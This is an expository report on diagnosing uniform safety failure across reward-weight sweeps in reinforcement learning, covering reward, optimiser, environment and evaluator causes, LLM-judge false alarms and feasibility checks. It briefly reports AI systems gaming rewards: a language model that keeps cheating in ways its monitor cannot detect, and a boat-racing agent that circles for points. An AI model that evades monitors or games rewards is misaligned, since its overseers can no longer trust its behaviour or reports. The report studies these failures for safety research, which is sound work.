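# When every reward in a family produces unsafe behaviour: four possible causes and how to tell them apart

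## What uniform failure is, and the four things that can cause it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes the rule that produces these numbers, and the rule usually has adjustable parts. For example, a delivery robot might earn one point for each parcel and lose points for each collision, but nobody knows beforehand how large that penalty should be. Designers therefore run a sweep, in which they train an agent on each of many values and test every agent for safety.

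Uniform failure means that every agent in the sweep fails the safety test. The designer may well have chosen the wrong kind of reward, but the same result can come from insufficient training, an environment in which no agent could behave safely, or a faulty test. Each cause needs a different repair.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) reports a sweep that came close to uniform failure. A video-game character had to cross an arena to a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and staying out of lava and not running out of energy 99% of the time each. The researchers turned each requirement into a penalty with its own weight and tried seven values per weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied. With the lava requirement added, two of 49 agents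 complied and also navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did both.

The sweep alone doesn't show why every choice of weights failed. The behaviour was possible, since the same researchers trained an agent in the same arena that reached the goal and met five requirements, including the original three. They used a method that adjusts the weights during training, so it is harder to know whether any fixed choice of the three weights would have worked. Good weights may have sat between the grid points, or there may have been none. Or some of the 343 choices may have been fine and the training too short. The agents in the two-penalty sweep, at least, trained for 3 million steps, while the five-requirement agent trained for 10 million.

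Something similar happens with language models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it cheating on arithmetic puzzles. The model kept cheating in a way the monitor could not catch, whatever the size of the penalty.

### Terms

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment as a set of states, the actions available to the agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a start state. In the arena, the state includes the agent's position, velocity and remaining energy, and the actions include moving, jumping and recharging. Most textbooks include the reward function in the MDP, but this report keeps it separate because a sweep changes only the reward.

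A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. "Recharge when energy falls below a fifth, otherwise walk towards the goal" is a policy, and so is choosing between actions by coin toss at every step. The return of a policy is the total or average reward it collects over time. An agent that gains 1 point for reaching the goal but loses 0.3 for each of two steps in lava has a return of 0.4. A policy is optimal for a reward function when no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies can be optimal for the same reward function.

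A reward family is a set of reward functions that differ only in adjustable numbers. In the arena the family is

R′ = R − αN − βL − γE

where R pays for progress towards the goal and for reaching it. N equals 1 at any step where the agent is not looking at the marker and 0 otherwise, and L and E do the same for standing in lava and for having no energy. Each choice of α, β and γ gives one member of the family. There are infinitely many members, and the largest sweep tried 343.

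The optimiser is the training algorithm that searches for a policy with high return. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state, and corrects its estimates after every step. Here the word also covers settings, training time and bugs in the code, since all of them affect which policy training produces. Practitioners often use it more narrowly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists six usual reasons why a run fails and adds that none of them is the optimizer. Yet its list includes bad configuration settings, silent faults where software frameworks meet, and infrastructure that fails hours into a run, which are all optimiser failures in the broad sense. The guide also calls the reward the most under-suspected of the six.

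The evaluator is whatever judges behaviour "safe" or "unsafe", whether a rule, a test run, a human or a language model. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives each of its small test environments a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores whether the agent reached its goal and did so safely. In one experiment by Ward and colleagues, a language model judged whether another model had cheated.

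The evaluator has to look at something other than the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, so an evaluator who looked only at the reward would have judged its play excellent.

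A safe policy is one that meets the stated safety requirement in the given environment. The verdict is a judgement of whether a policy does so, and it can be wrong. The requirement should also include any useful work the designer insists on. When Roy and colleagues first imposed five requirements at once, their agent learned to satisfy them but failed completely at the navigation task. If the requirement left out the task, that agent would count as a success.

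### The four causes

Call a reward a safe member of its family if all of its optimal policies are safe. The four possible causes of uniform failure are then:

1. The reward: safe policies exist, but no reward in the family is a safe member.
2. The optimiser: the designer tested a safe member, but the optimiser returned some other, unsafe policy in place of an optimal one.
3. The environment: the set of safe policies is empty.
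4. The evaluator: a returned policy is safe, and the evaluator's verdict on it is "unsafe".

Krakovna and colleagues provide a simple example of the reward causing the failure. In their Box environment, the agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest path leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, which a slightly longer path avoids. One penalty they tried depends on whether the agent can get back to an earlier state of the world. Pushing the box in either direction makes that impossible, so the penalty reaches its maximum on both paths, and increasing its weight gives the agent no reason to take the longer one. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300, and even the best scored 0, the same as the unsafe path. Two other kinds of penalty got near-perfect scores in the same environment with the same learning algorithm, so a safe policy existed and the algorithm could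 find it when the reward favoured it.

The optimiser can cause uniform failure. Roy and colleagues note that current deep reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimal policy, so a designer can write a correct reward and still get the wrong behaviour.

They also produced the environment cause on purpose, by requiring their agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible for it. Their method raised the weight on that requirement for as long as the agent failed to meet it. In the plain version of the method, the weight kept growing until training broke down. A designer sweeping over fixed weights by hand would also have failed at every weight.

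The evaluator can cause uniform failure only by judging safe behaviour to be unsafe. For example, a checker could count standing next to lava as standing in it. Ward and colleagues' monitors made the opposite mistake and missed real cheating. Such mistakes make a sweep look safer than it is, so they cannot produce uniform failure.

These four causes cover almost every possibility. Suppose that at least one safe policy exists and that the evaluator was right about every agent, so every returned policy really was unsafe. If one of the tested rewards was a safe member of the family, the optimiser failed to find what that reward favoured. If none of them was, either the family contains no safe member, which is the reward cause, or it contains one that the designer never tried, which is the possibility the four causes leave out.

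That untried safe member is a fifth possibility, and the sweep alone can't distinguish it from the reward cause. It is plausible, because only two weight pairs in the 49-run sweep gave a good result, and a coarser grid could easily have missed both. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a search for a penalty weight that would make half of a neural network's parameters zero. The search took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target. Someone who stopped after five would have recorded only failures, even though the family contained a good member.

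The causes also differ in the evidence needed to establish them. The optimiser and evaluator causes concern what happened in particular runs, so one clear instance is enough to establish either. The reward cause is a claim about every reward in the family, and the environment cause is a claim about every possible policy. When the family is infinite, no finite number of failed runs can prove either claim.

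Some of these causes cannot occur together. The environment cause excludes the other three, because if the environment permits no safe policy, there is none for a reward to favour, an optimiser to miss or an evaluator to wrongly reject. The reward cause excludes the optimiser cause, because the family has no safe member on which to test the optimiser. But a false alarm can occur alongside either the reward cause or the optimiser cause. An optimiser that stops short of the optimum may find a safe policy that its reward does not favour, and a bad evaluator may then reject it.

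### Safe members and tied members

A reward in the family is a safe member only if all its optimal policies are safe. A reward can have several optimal policies, and if some are safe and others are not, it is a tied member.

An example from Ramirez and colleagues shows the difference with one variable and no agent at all. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to make cos x as small as possible, under the requirement that sin x stay at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The penalised version drops the requirement and minimises cos x + c·sin x, where c is the adjustable weight. For every c below 1, the only minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and the requirement fails. For every c above 1, the only minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and the requirement holds. At exactly c = 1 both points are minima. In the present vocabulary, weights above 1 are safe members, the weight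 1 is a tied member, and weights below 1 are neither. (The safe members are not much use. They sit at x = 0, where cos x is as large as it gets, and no weight picks out the best point that meets the requirement. If the designer insists on that point, the family has no safe member left.)

In an MDP, ties can be unavoidable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers an environment with two states and two actions, where acceptable behaviour means using each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, and the other two use the same action in both states. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, because one policy uses the first action there and the other uses the second. The two unacceptable policies are therefore optimal too. Abel and colleagues want a reward to make every acceptable policy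 optimal and every other policy strictly worse, and no reward can do that in this environment. Finding a safe member is easier, because a reward whose only optimal policy is one of the two acceptable ones would do.

With a tied member, safety depends on which optimal policy the optimiser returns. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that natural policy gradient, a standard training method, converges to one particular optimal policy, roughly the one that keeps its choices most random. Other methods end by fixing a single action in each state. Two optimisers can therefore both find an optimal policy for the same reward, one safe and the other unsafe. If the designer ran the sweep with the second optimiser, they would see a failure that the first would have avoided.

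Exact ties are easily broken, and near-ties probably cause more harm in practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent trained on a video game that rewarded it only for collecting a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level instead. During training, the two behaviours coincided so often that the reward barely distinguished them, but afterwards they no longer did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that this kind of failure is possible when training only approximately maximizes expected return, which is usually the case.

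Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, build a safety margin into the definition for this reason. They require every policy whose return lies within ε of the best to be admissible, where ε is some positive number:

{π : return(π) > best return − ε} ⊆ admissible policies

This condition assumes that the agent breaks ties in favour of unsafe behaviour, and also covers an optimiser that gets close to the best return without reaching it. A safe member in the plain sense meets the same condition with a margin of zero. The plain sense is enough to state the causes, but a designer who wants a reward to work in practice should want the margin.

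### Several causes in one sweep

The runs in a sweep can all fail for different reasons. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, has an example with one adjustable number, the reward for falling into a pit. The trained agent headed for the pit when that reward was +20 and also when it was +5. An exact calculation shows that heading for the pit is optimal only when the reward exceeds 7.774. At +20, then, the agent was following the optimal policy, which Q-learning found in all ten runs. At +5 the optimal policy avoids the pit, and the agent had not learned well enough to find it.

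More training might well fix the agent's behaviour at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent reach the pit more reliably. The exercise's designers at first mistook the +5 case for a faulty reward, even though the environment was small enough to solve exactly.

By the definitions above, a sweep over these two values counts as an optimiser failure, because it included a safe member (+5) that the optimiser missed. That does not make +20 a good reward. The four causes explain why every run in a sweep was unsafe, so a designer who wants to repair a single run has to diagnose that run separately.

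In larger environments nobody can compute the optimal policy to check. *FARL* (2026), which describes an automated system for designing reinforcement learning set-ups, gives the example of an agent that touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. The reward may encourage approaching the object but not keeping hold of it, or the agent's observations may make it hard to learn where the target is. In the first case, a new reward should make the agent hold on for longer. In the second, new observations should make its movements more target-directed. *FARL* also warns that a design that fails with one learning algorithm or training budget may work with another.

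### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a small example, the monitoring problem, that can illustrate all four causes. An agent moves among three regions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. It starts in region 0 and makes one move per time step.

| Region | Where the agent may go next | Reward per step spent there |
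|---|---|---|
| 0 | region 1 or region 2 | 1 |
| 1 | stay in region 1, or return to region 0 | w1 |
| 2 | stay in region 2, or return to region 0 | w2 |

The agent can never stay in region 0 for two steps running, and it can get from region 1 to region 2 only by way of region 0. The reward family consists of all choices of the two weights w1 and w2. The return is the long-run average reward per step. If x0, x1 and x2 are the shares of time that the agent spends in the three regions in the long run, then

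return = x0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2

A policy is safe if two of these shares, x1 and x2, are at least c1 and c2 respectively, where c1 and c2 are numbers between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance. These minimums must hold on every run, not just on average over many runs. For example, a guard may have to watch two rooms and pass through a corridor to get from one to the other. If only the average mattered, the guard could toss a coin on the first day to choose a room and stay there forever, because each room would still get half of the guard's time in expectation.

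The agent trains on a reward that includes the weights w1 and w2 but not the minimums c1 and c2. After training, the evaluator watches the agent for some number of steps, measures the shares, and compares them with the minimums.

In this example, setting both w1 and w2 to 1 produces a tie. Every step then gives a reward of 1 wherever the agent is, so all policies have the same return and are optimal. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, any safe policy is therefore among them, but the reward doesn't help the optimiser find it. If the optimiser settles on one fixed action per region, the agent will always go from region 0 to the same neighbour and never visit the other. If it leaves the choices random, the agent will keep visiting both, but whether it visits them often enough depends on c1 and c2.

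The following sections cover the four causes one at a time. The regions, the moves and the form of the reward stay the same throughout, but c1 and c2 change. Where the cause lies in the training or the test, that changes too.

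## When the evaluation calls safe behaviour unsafe

When the evaluator is the reason every reward fails the evaluation, it is labelling safe behaviour unsafe. This mistake is called a false alarm, and the opposite mistake is a miss. A false alarm can come from any of three faults.

The evaluator may be noisy, meaning that it checks the right thing but sometimes gets it wrong. In the monitoring problem, for example, a position sensor might miss one in a hundred visits to region 1. The agent's share of time there would then look too small on some runs and correct on others.

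The evaluator may apply a rule that differs from the safety requirement. It can then reject safe agents every time, even if it applies the rule perfectly.

The measurement may also produce the same evidence for safe and unsafe behaviour. Suppose a log records the agent's region only at odd-numbered steps. If one agent alternates between regions 0 and 1, another alternates between regions 0 and 2, and both start in region 0 at step 1, every log entry for both agents is region 0. Only one of them may meet a requirement about time in region 1, but no rule applied to this log can distinguish them.

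### A sweep that fails because of the test

In this example, c1 is 1/2 and c2 is 0, so the agent must spend at least half its time in region 1 and may ignore region 2. The designer sets w2 to 0 and tries nine values of w1, from 0.1 to 0.9.

An agent that alternates between regions 0 and 1 earns 1 and w1 in turn, an average of (1 + w1)/2 per step. Staying in region 1 earns only w1 per step, which is less whenever w1 is below 1. Time in region 2 earns nothing. Alternating is therefore the best behaviour under all nine rewards, and it puts the agent in region 1 exactly half the time. All nine rewards are safe members, and we can suppose the optimiser always finds the optimal policy.

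The evaluator now monitors each agent for 51 steps. Each agent starts in region 0, so it is in region 0 on odd-numbered steps and in region 1 on even-numbered ones. It spends 25 of the 51 steps (49.0%) in region 1, and the evaluator classifies all nine agents as unsafe.

Repeating the sweep with more seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training, doesn't strengthen the evidence against the reward here. With ten seeds per weight, the designer gets 90 failures instead of nine, but all 90 agents follow the same policy and the environment has no randomness, so the designer has run one test 90 times. Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help either. After 501 steps the share is 250/501, or 49.9%, and the agent still fails. After 50 steps the share is exactly half, and the agent passes.

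This evaluator uses the wrong criterion. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state the requirement as a long-run average, the limit the share approaches as the number of steps grows, but the evaluator applied the same threshold to a short run that always begins outside region 1.

### Noisy verdicts

Much of the recent evidence on false alarms comes from language models that judge the output of other language models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give hazardous answers when users disguise requests to get around safeguards. A group of language models judged each answer, flagging 37.9% of those that humans had labelled safe and passing 16.4% of those labelled hazardous. The researchers had deliberately kept missed hazards low, which tends to raise false alarms, and this set-up gave the best balance among those they tried.

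Suppose a designer used such an evaluator on ten responses from each agent and called the agent unsafe if any response was flagged. (The benchmark itself compares rates instead.) A perfectly safe agent passes only if all ten verdicts are correct. If the errors are independent, that happens with probability 0.621 to the tenth power, or about 0.009, so the agent fails about 99% of the time. In a sweep of twenty perfectly safe agents, all twenty would fail with probability 84%. For a safe agent to pass this test 95% of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to be about half a percent per response.

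These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent, which they often aren't. If twenty agents all give the same safe response to a single prompt, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, a false-alarm rate of 37.9% means a 37.9% chance that the judge flags all twenty. If the twenty verdicts were independent, the chance would be less than one in 200 million. Agents in a sweep can behave very alike, as all nine did in the monitoring example, so a shared error is a much more plausible cause of uniform failure than many independent errors.

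Adding judges helps less than one might expect because judges often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine language-model judges overlapped so much that their votes provided about as much evidence as two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed also shared many of their errors.

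### Correcting the flagged rate

A designer who knows the evaluator's error rates can work back from the share of responses it flags to the share that are really unsafe. Call the true unsafe rate r, the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m. The evaluator flags a share 1 − m of the unsafe responses and a share f of the safe ones, so

flagged rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f = f + r(1 − f − m)

and therefore

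r = (flagged rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), which has long been used to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

With the MLCommons error rates, the denominator is 1 − 0.379 − 0.164 = 0.457. If the evaluator flags 45% of an agent's responses, the estimate is (0.45 − 0.379)/0.457, or about 16%. If it flags 38%, the estimate is close to zero.

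The denominator measures how well the evaluator separates safe from unsafe responses, and is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction needs an evaluator that beats guessing. If the evaluator barely beats it, the corrected estimate becomes very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Even with a denominator of 0.457, the estimate of 16% would become 24% if the false-alarm rate were really 33%, and 5% if it were 43%.

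The designer therefore needs a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which takes many human labels. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses labelled by humans, the confidence interval that Lee and colleagues derive would extend about 18 percentage points either side of the 16% estimate, however many responses the evaluator judged. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, since most of the responses are safe, so further labels should go mainly to safe responses. Lee and colleagues' procedure for dividing up the labels starts with a pilot of about ten of each kind and uses the result to allocate the rest.

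The correction also assumes that the error rates measured on the labelled responses hold for the responses under test. The MLCommons results violate this assumption. Across the whole benchmark, the evaluator flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to disguised ones. Both are below the measured false-alarm rate, so the formula gives −59% and −42%. An evaluator that does better than guessing cannot have a false-alarm rate higher than the share of responses it flags, so the real false-alarm rate on the disguised requests was at most 18.65%.

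The 859 labelled responses came from only 15 original requests and were probably harder to judge than the rest, so the 99% failure rate calculated above applies to responses like them. At a false-alarm rate of 18.65%, a safe agent would still fail the ten-response test 87% of the time, which is far too often.

Error rates can also differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on exam questions. In biology, one judge had a denominator of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler also found a case where correcting both models' results with the same error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In a sweep, error rates measured on one agent may therefore mislead a designer who uses them to correct another agent's results.

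Correlated errors are a smaller problem for the formula. The estimate is still right on average, but a confidence interval that assumes independent errors will be too narrow.

The error rates and the flagged rate must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in transaction agents. The paper had a detection rate for each type of defect, but the formula needed one per turn of conversation, so it presents its corrected figures only as a rough illustration. In the ten-response test, the false-alarm rate is 37.9% per response but 99% per agent, so the designer should expect nearly every agent in a sweep to fail, whether or not the agents are safe.

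### What safe behaviour judges reject

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied AI office assistants that store past emails and draw on them when writing new ones. To test whether memory made the assistants less safe, they had each one answer the same emails with and without its memory, and a language model judged the answers. A human then checked 855 of these pairs of answers.

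Among the answers written with memory, the judge raised 112 false alarms and missed only two unsafe answers. The false alarms were unevenly spread, with 58 in 252 answers from a simulated university office but only two in 186 answers to real emails from the energy company Enron. For the Enron emails, correcting with the pooled error rates would turn a flagged rate of 11% into −7%, although the human found about 10% of the answers unsafe.

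Memory also changed the judge's error rate. The judge flagged as unsafe about 17% of the safe answers written with memory, but under 5% of those written without it. In the checked sample, memory raised the unsafe rate by 11 percentage points according to the human and 20 according to the judge. Memory did make the assistants less safe, but the judge made the effect look almost twice as large. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors can't explain their main finding, that violations increase as memory accumulates, because none of the types of error depends on how much the assistant has stored. That seems right for the trend, but it doesn't correct the judge's overestimate of the difference between answers with and without memory.

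Of the 159 disagreements between judge and human, 78 arose because the judge treated standard office work as a violation, which is a wrong criterion. In 31, the judge cited information that did not appear in the answer. In 26, it mistook a person's own data for someone else's. For example, when a student asked about his graduation and the assistant confirmed what was in his own record, the judge called this a breach of confidentiality.

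Blind measurements are easier to study when the researcher controls what the judge can see. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started from 193 correct runs of tasks in a simulated patient-record system. Each run had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter check of the individual steps. Ghafouri then made 416 copies that each contained one clinical error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test, and another 60 with only harmless changes, such as reordered fields. Six language models judged every run, with varying amounts of the evidence in view.

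When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They did no better than chance at telling a correct run from a faulty copy with the same final answer, because they were shown identical material for both. When the judges could also see the agent's actions and the record system's replies, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs and caught most of the errors. Changing the judges' instructions had much less effect than giving them this extra evidence. Combining all six judges barely improved on the best one, since they tended to make the same mistakes.

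An evaluation that lacks the evidence it needs does not always raise false alarms. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory test. Missing evidence leads to uniform failure only if the evaluator tends to judge such cases "unsafe".

### Apparent false alarms

Designers may prefer to blame the evaluator when it flags behaviour as unsafe, but they can call the flag a false alarm only if they know the behaviour was safe. The label they use to judge this can be wrong or too narrow.

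In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted false claims in source documents and had three language models answer questions from the altered text. The same three models then judged the answers against the original documents. An automatic label recorded whether each answer repeated the planted claim. A false alarm occurred when a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim.

A human re-examined 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error of another kind. For instance, one answer avoided a planted claim about the US securities regulator but wrongly credited the regulator with changing the lease accounting rules. Two more cases were mislabelled, one was unclear, and none was a definite false alarm.

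Only one reviewer checked the sample, which was not random, so these numbers don't show how common genuine false alarms are. They do illustrate how a designer could mistake a correct flag for a false alarm. Suppose the designer has confirmed that every agent in a sweep stays out of lava, but the evaluator still flags them all. The flags might be about collisions. Before deciding that the evaluator is wrong, the designer should check that it and the label use the same definition of unsafe behaviour.

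### Positive and negative controls

A designer can test the evaluator without training any agents. The positive control is a reference policy known on independent grounds to be safe, such as one the designer wrote by hand and checked step by step. If the evaluator flags it as unsafe, the evaluator is wrong about at least one safe policy. The negative control is a policy known to be unsafe, which the evaluator should flag.

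(The names can confuse. Studies of safety judges, such as *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), often treat "unsafe" as the positive result, so a "false positive" there is a false alarm. The controls here take their names from the verdict that the designer hopes to see.)

Here is how three policies do on the 51-step test, where the requirement is at least half the time in region 1:

| Policy | Long-run share in region 1 | Share in 51 steps | Truth | Verdict |
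|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between regions 0 and 1 | 50% | 25/51 = 49.0% | safe | unsafe |
| Go to region 1 and stay there | 100% | 50/51 = 98.0% | safe | safe |
| Alternate between regions 0 and 2 | 0% | 0/51 = 0% | unsafe | unsafe |

A good reference policy should be close to the limit of what the requirement allows, and it should behave like the agents in the sweep. The agent that alternates between regions 0 and 1 exposes the fault because it only just meets the requirement. A designer who submitted only the agent that stays in region 1 would see it pass and wrongly conclude that the test was sound.

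An evaluator that passes everything would also pass the safe reference policy, so the designer also needs a negative control, a policy known to be unsafe. If the evaluator flags both policies, its threshold may be too strict, or the evidence it receives may not distinguish safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. The designer can find out which by comparing the logs from the two policies. If the logs are identical, changing the threshold won't help.

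Submitting each control once isn't enough if the evaluator is noisy. As a rule of thumb, if the evaluator raises no flags on n independent safe cases, its false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n. Thirty clean results support a rate below 10%. The ten-response test needed a rate of about half a percent, which would take about 600 clean results to support.

Ghafouri combined the two controls by pairing each faulty run with the correct run it came from. The score was the rate at which a judge flagged the faulty runs minus the rate at which it flagged the correct ones, so a judge that flags every run scores zero even though it catches every error.

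### Repairing the evaluator

If the criterion is wrong, the designer should change it. In the monitoring problem, using an even number of steps would fix the criterion for the agent that alternates between regions 0 and 1. A more general fix is to allow a small tolerance. Over an odd number of steps n, this agent falls short of one half by 1/(2n), which is about one percentage point for 51 steps and a hundredth of a point for 5,001. A tolerance also accepts agents that are slightly unsafe, so it is better to evaluate over more steps and keep the tolerance small.

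A measurement that lacks relevant evidence needs that evidence added. The incomplete log has to record every step, just as the clinical judges needed to see the replies from the record system.

A noisy evaluator needs recalibration. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, recalibrated 21 language-model evaluators. For many of the evaluators, the company required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. It also chose the judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear and serious problems counted as failures. The share of flags that pointed to a real problem rose from 0.6% to 49%.

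They also wrote 570 examples of severe failures as a negative control, and the recalibrated evaluators caught all of them. This is reassuring about severe failures but gives little evidence about subtle ones, because the team deliberately left out borderline cases. Requiring several runs to agree removes only the errors that vary from run to run, so if a judge misreads a response the same way every time, the wrong verdict will stand.

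Recalibration may not last, either. Rohlfs and colleagues report that when a vendor upgraded one of their judge models, the pass rate on factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the product had not become less accurate. A designer who sees a whole sweep fail should check whether the evaluator has changed since the last sweep that passed.

Humans can also review a sample of the verdicts. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses a judge's confidence to choose which responses people check, and limits the share of unsafe responses that escape review. The task is simpler when the evaluator has failed every agent, because reviewers only have flagged behaviour to check. If they find one agent that is clearly safe, they have shown that the evaluator caused the uniform result, though the other agents may still be unsafe.

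Human verdicts can be wrong. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people could tell faulty reinforcement learning programs from sound ones. People did well in simple environments, but an automated check did better than they did in complex ones. In the MLCommons study, nine reviewers agreed closely on whether 40 responses were unsafe, but a single person labelled all the others.

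The wrong repair is to leave the evaluator alone and keep changing the reward until an agent passes, which is easy to do in the monitoring problem. Once w1 is above 1, the best behaviour is to go to region 1 and stay there, and the evaluator measures 98.0% and passes the agent. The earlier agents were all safe and spent half their time in region 0, while the new one spends no time there after the first step. The designer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the earlier weights were too low.

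With a noisy evaluator, the designer may be waiting for a safe agent to pass by chance. If each safe agent has a 99% chance of failing, the designer must test 100 of them on average to get one pass, and the one that passes is no safer than the rest.

The search can also end with an agent that really is unsafe, since an evaluator that raises false alarms usually misses some unsafe behaviour too. A designer who keeps only what the evaluator approves may select for the unsafe behaviour it misses. The cheating language model that Ward and colleagues penalised is a similar case.

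## When the environment permits no safe behaviour

If no policy in an environment meets the safety requirement, no reward will produce one that does, however many the designer tries. The designer has to change the environment or the requirement.

The monitoring problem becomes impossible when c1 and c2 are both 0.6, because the agent would have to spend at least 60% of its time in region 1 and at least 60% in region 2, a total of at least 120%. This sum is a certificate, meaning a short, checkable proof that a set of requirements cannot all be met. It shows that no policy can meet both requirements, so no reward can produce one that does.

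No pair of weights meets both minimums here, but the sweep could easily mislead the designer into thinking that one does. With w1 = 2 and w2 = 0, the best behaviour is to stay in region 1, which meets the first minimum. Swapping the weights produces behaviour that meets the second. A designer could then spend a long time looking for a pair in between that meets both.

### Testing for a safe policy with a linear programme

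Adding up the minimums doesn't always reveal the problem. Suppose the designer's only requirement was that the agent spend 60% of its time in region 0. That is also impossible, because the agent must leave region 0 after every step there and so can spend at most half its time in it. A general test has to account for the moves the agent can make.

The test uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the share of time x(s,a) that the policy spends in each state s taking each action a. The designer asks whether there are any numbers x(s,a), none of them negative, that satisfy three kinds of condition:

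Σ x(s,a) = 1, summing over all states and actions

Σ x(s′,a) over actions a = Σ P(s′ | s,a)·x(s,a) over all s and a, for every state s′

Σ gᵢ(s,a)·x(s,a) ≥ cᵢ, for every safety requirement i

Here P(s′ | s,a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s, and gᵢ is whatever requirement i measures. In the monitoring problem, g₁ is 1 in region 1 and 0 elsewhere. The first condition makes the shares add up to all of the agent's time. The second makes the agent enter each state as often as it leaves, and the third is the safety requirement itself. All the conditions are linear, so this is a linear programme that standard software can solve, and it doesn't include the reward.

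(This version assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. If some moves are irreversible, the programme needs extra variables to track where the agent can end up from its start state.)

If the programme has a solution, the designer can turn it into a policy by choosing each action in proportion to its share of the time spent in that state. For c1 = c2 = 0.4, one solution is:

| Move | Share of time | Probability of choosing it |
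|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| Stay in 1 | 0.3 | 3/4 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| Stay in 2 | 0.3 | 3/4 |
| 2 to 0 | 0.1 | 1/4 |

This agent tosses a coin in region 0 to choose between regions 1 and 2, then stays in the chosen region for four steps on average. In the long run it spends 40% of its time in region 1, 40% in region 2 and 20% in region 0. The designer can submit this reference policy to the evaluator as a positive control. Its existence doesn't show that any reward in the family favours it, since Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that there are achievable requirements that no choice of reward weights can meet.

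One case needs care. At c1 = c2 = 0.5 the agent has no time left for region 0, so the only solution has it staying in region 1 for half the time and in region 2 for the other half, with no moves between them. The only way to follow that solution is to toss a coin at the start and stay in one room forever, like the guard whose shares are right only on average. A designer who needs the shares to hold on every run should therefore check that the solution includes moves connecting all the states it uses. (An agent with a memory could do it, by making each stay longer than the last so that its trips through region 0 take up a vanishing share of its time. The policies considered here depend only on the current state.)

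### What a certificate contains

When a linear programme has no solution, there is always a proof of this that anyone can check by adding up. The result is called Farkas' lemma. For a table of numbers A and a list of limits b, exactly one of these is true:

- There is an x ≥ 0 with Ax ≤ b.
- There is a y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy < 0.

The list y gives a weight to each condition. Multiplying each condition by its weight and adding them all together produces a contradiction. For the monitoring problem at 0.6, the conditions that matter are

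−x1 ≤ −0.6

−x2 ≤ −0.6

x0 + x1 + x2 ≤ 1

With a weight of 1 on each, they add up to x0 ≤ −0.2, and no share of time can be negative.

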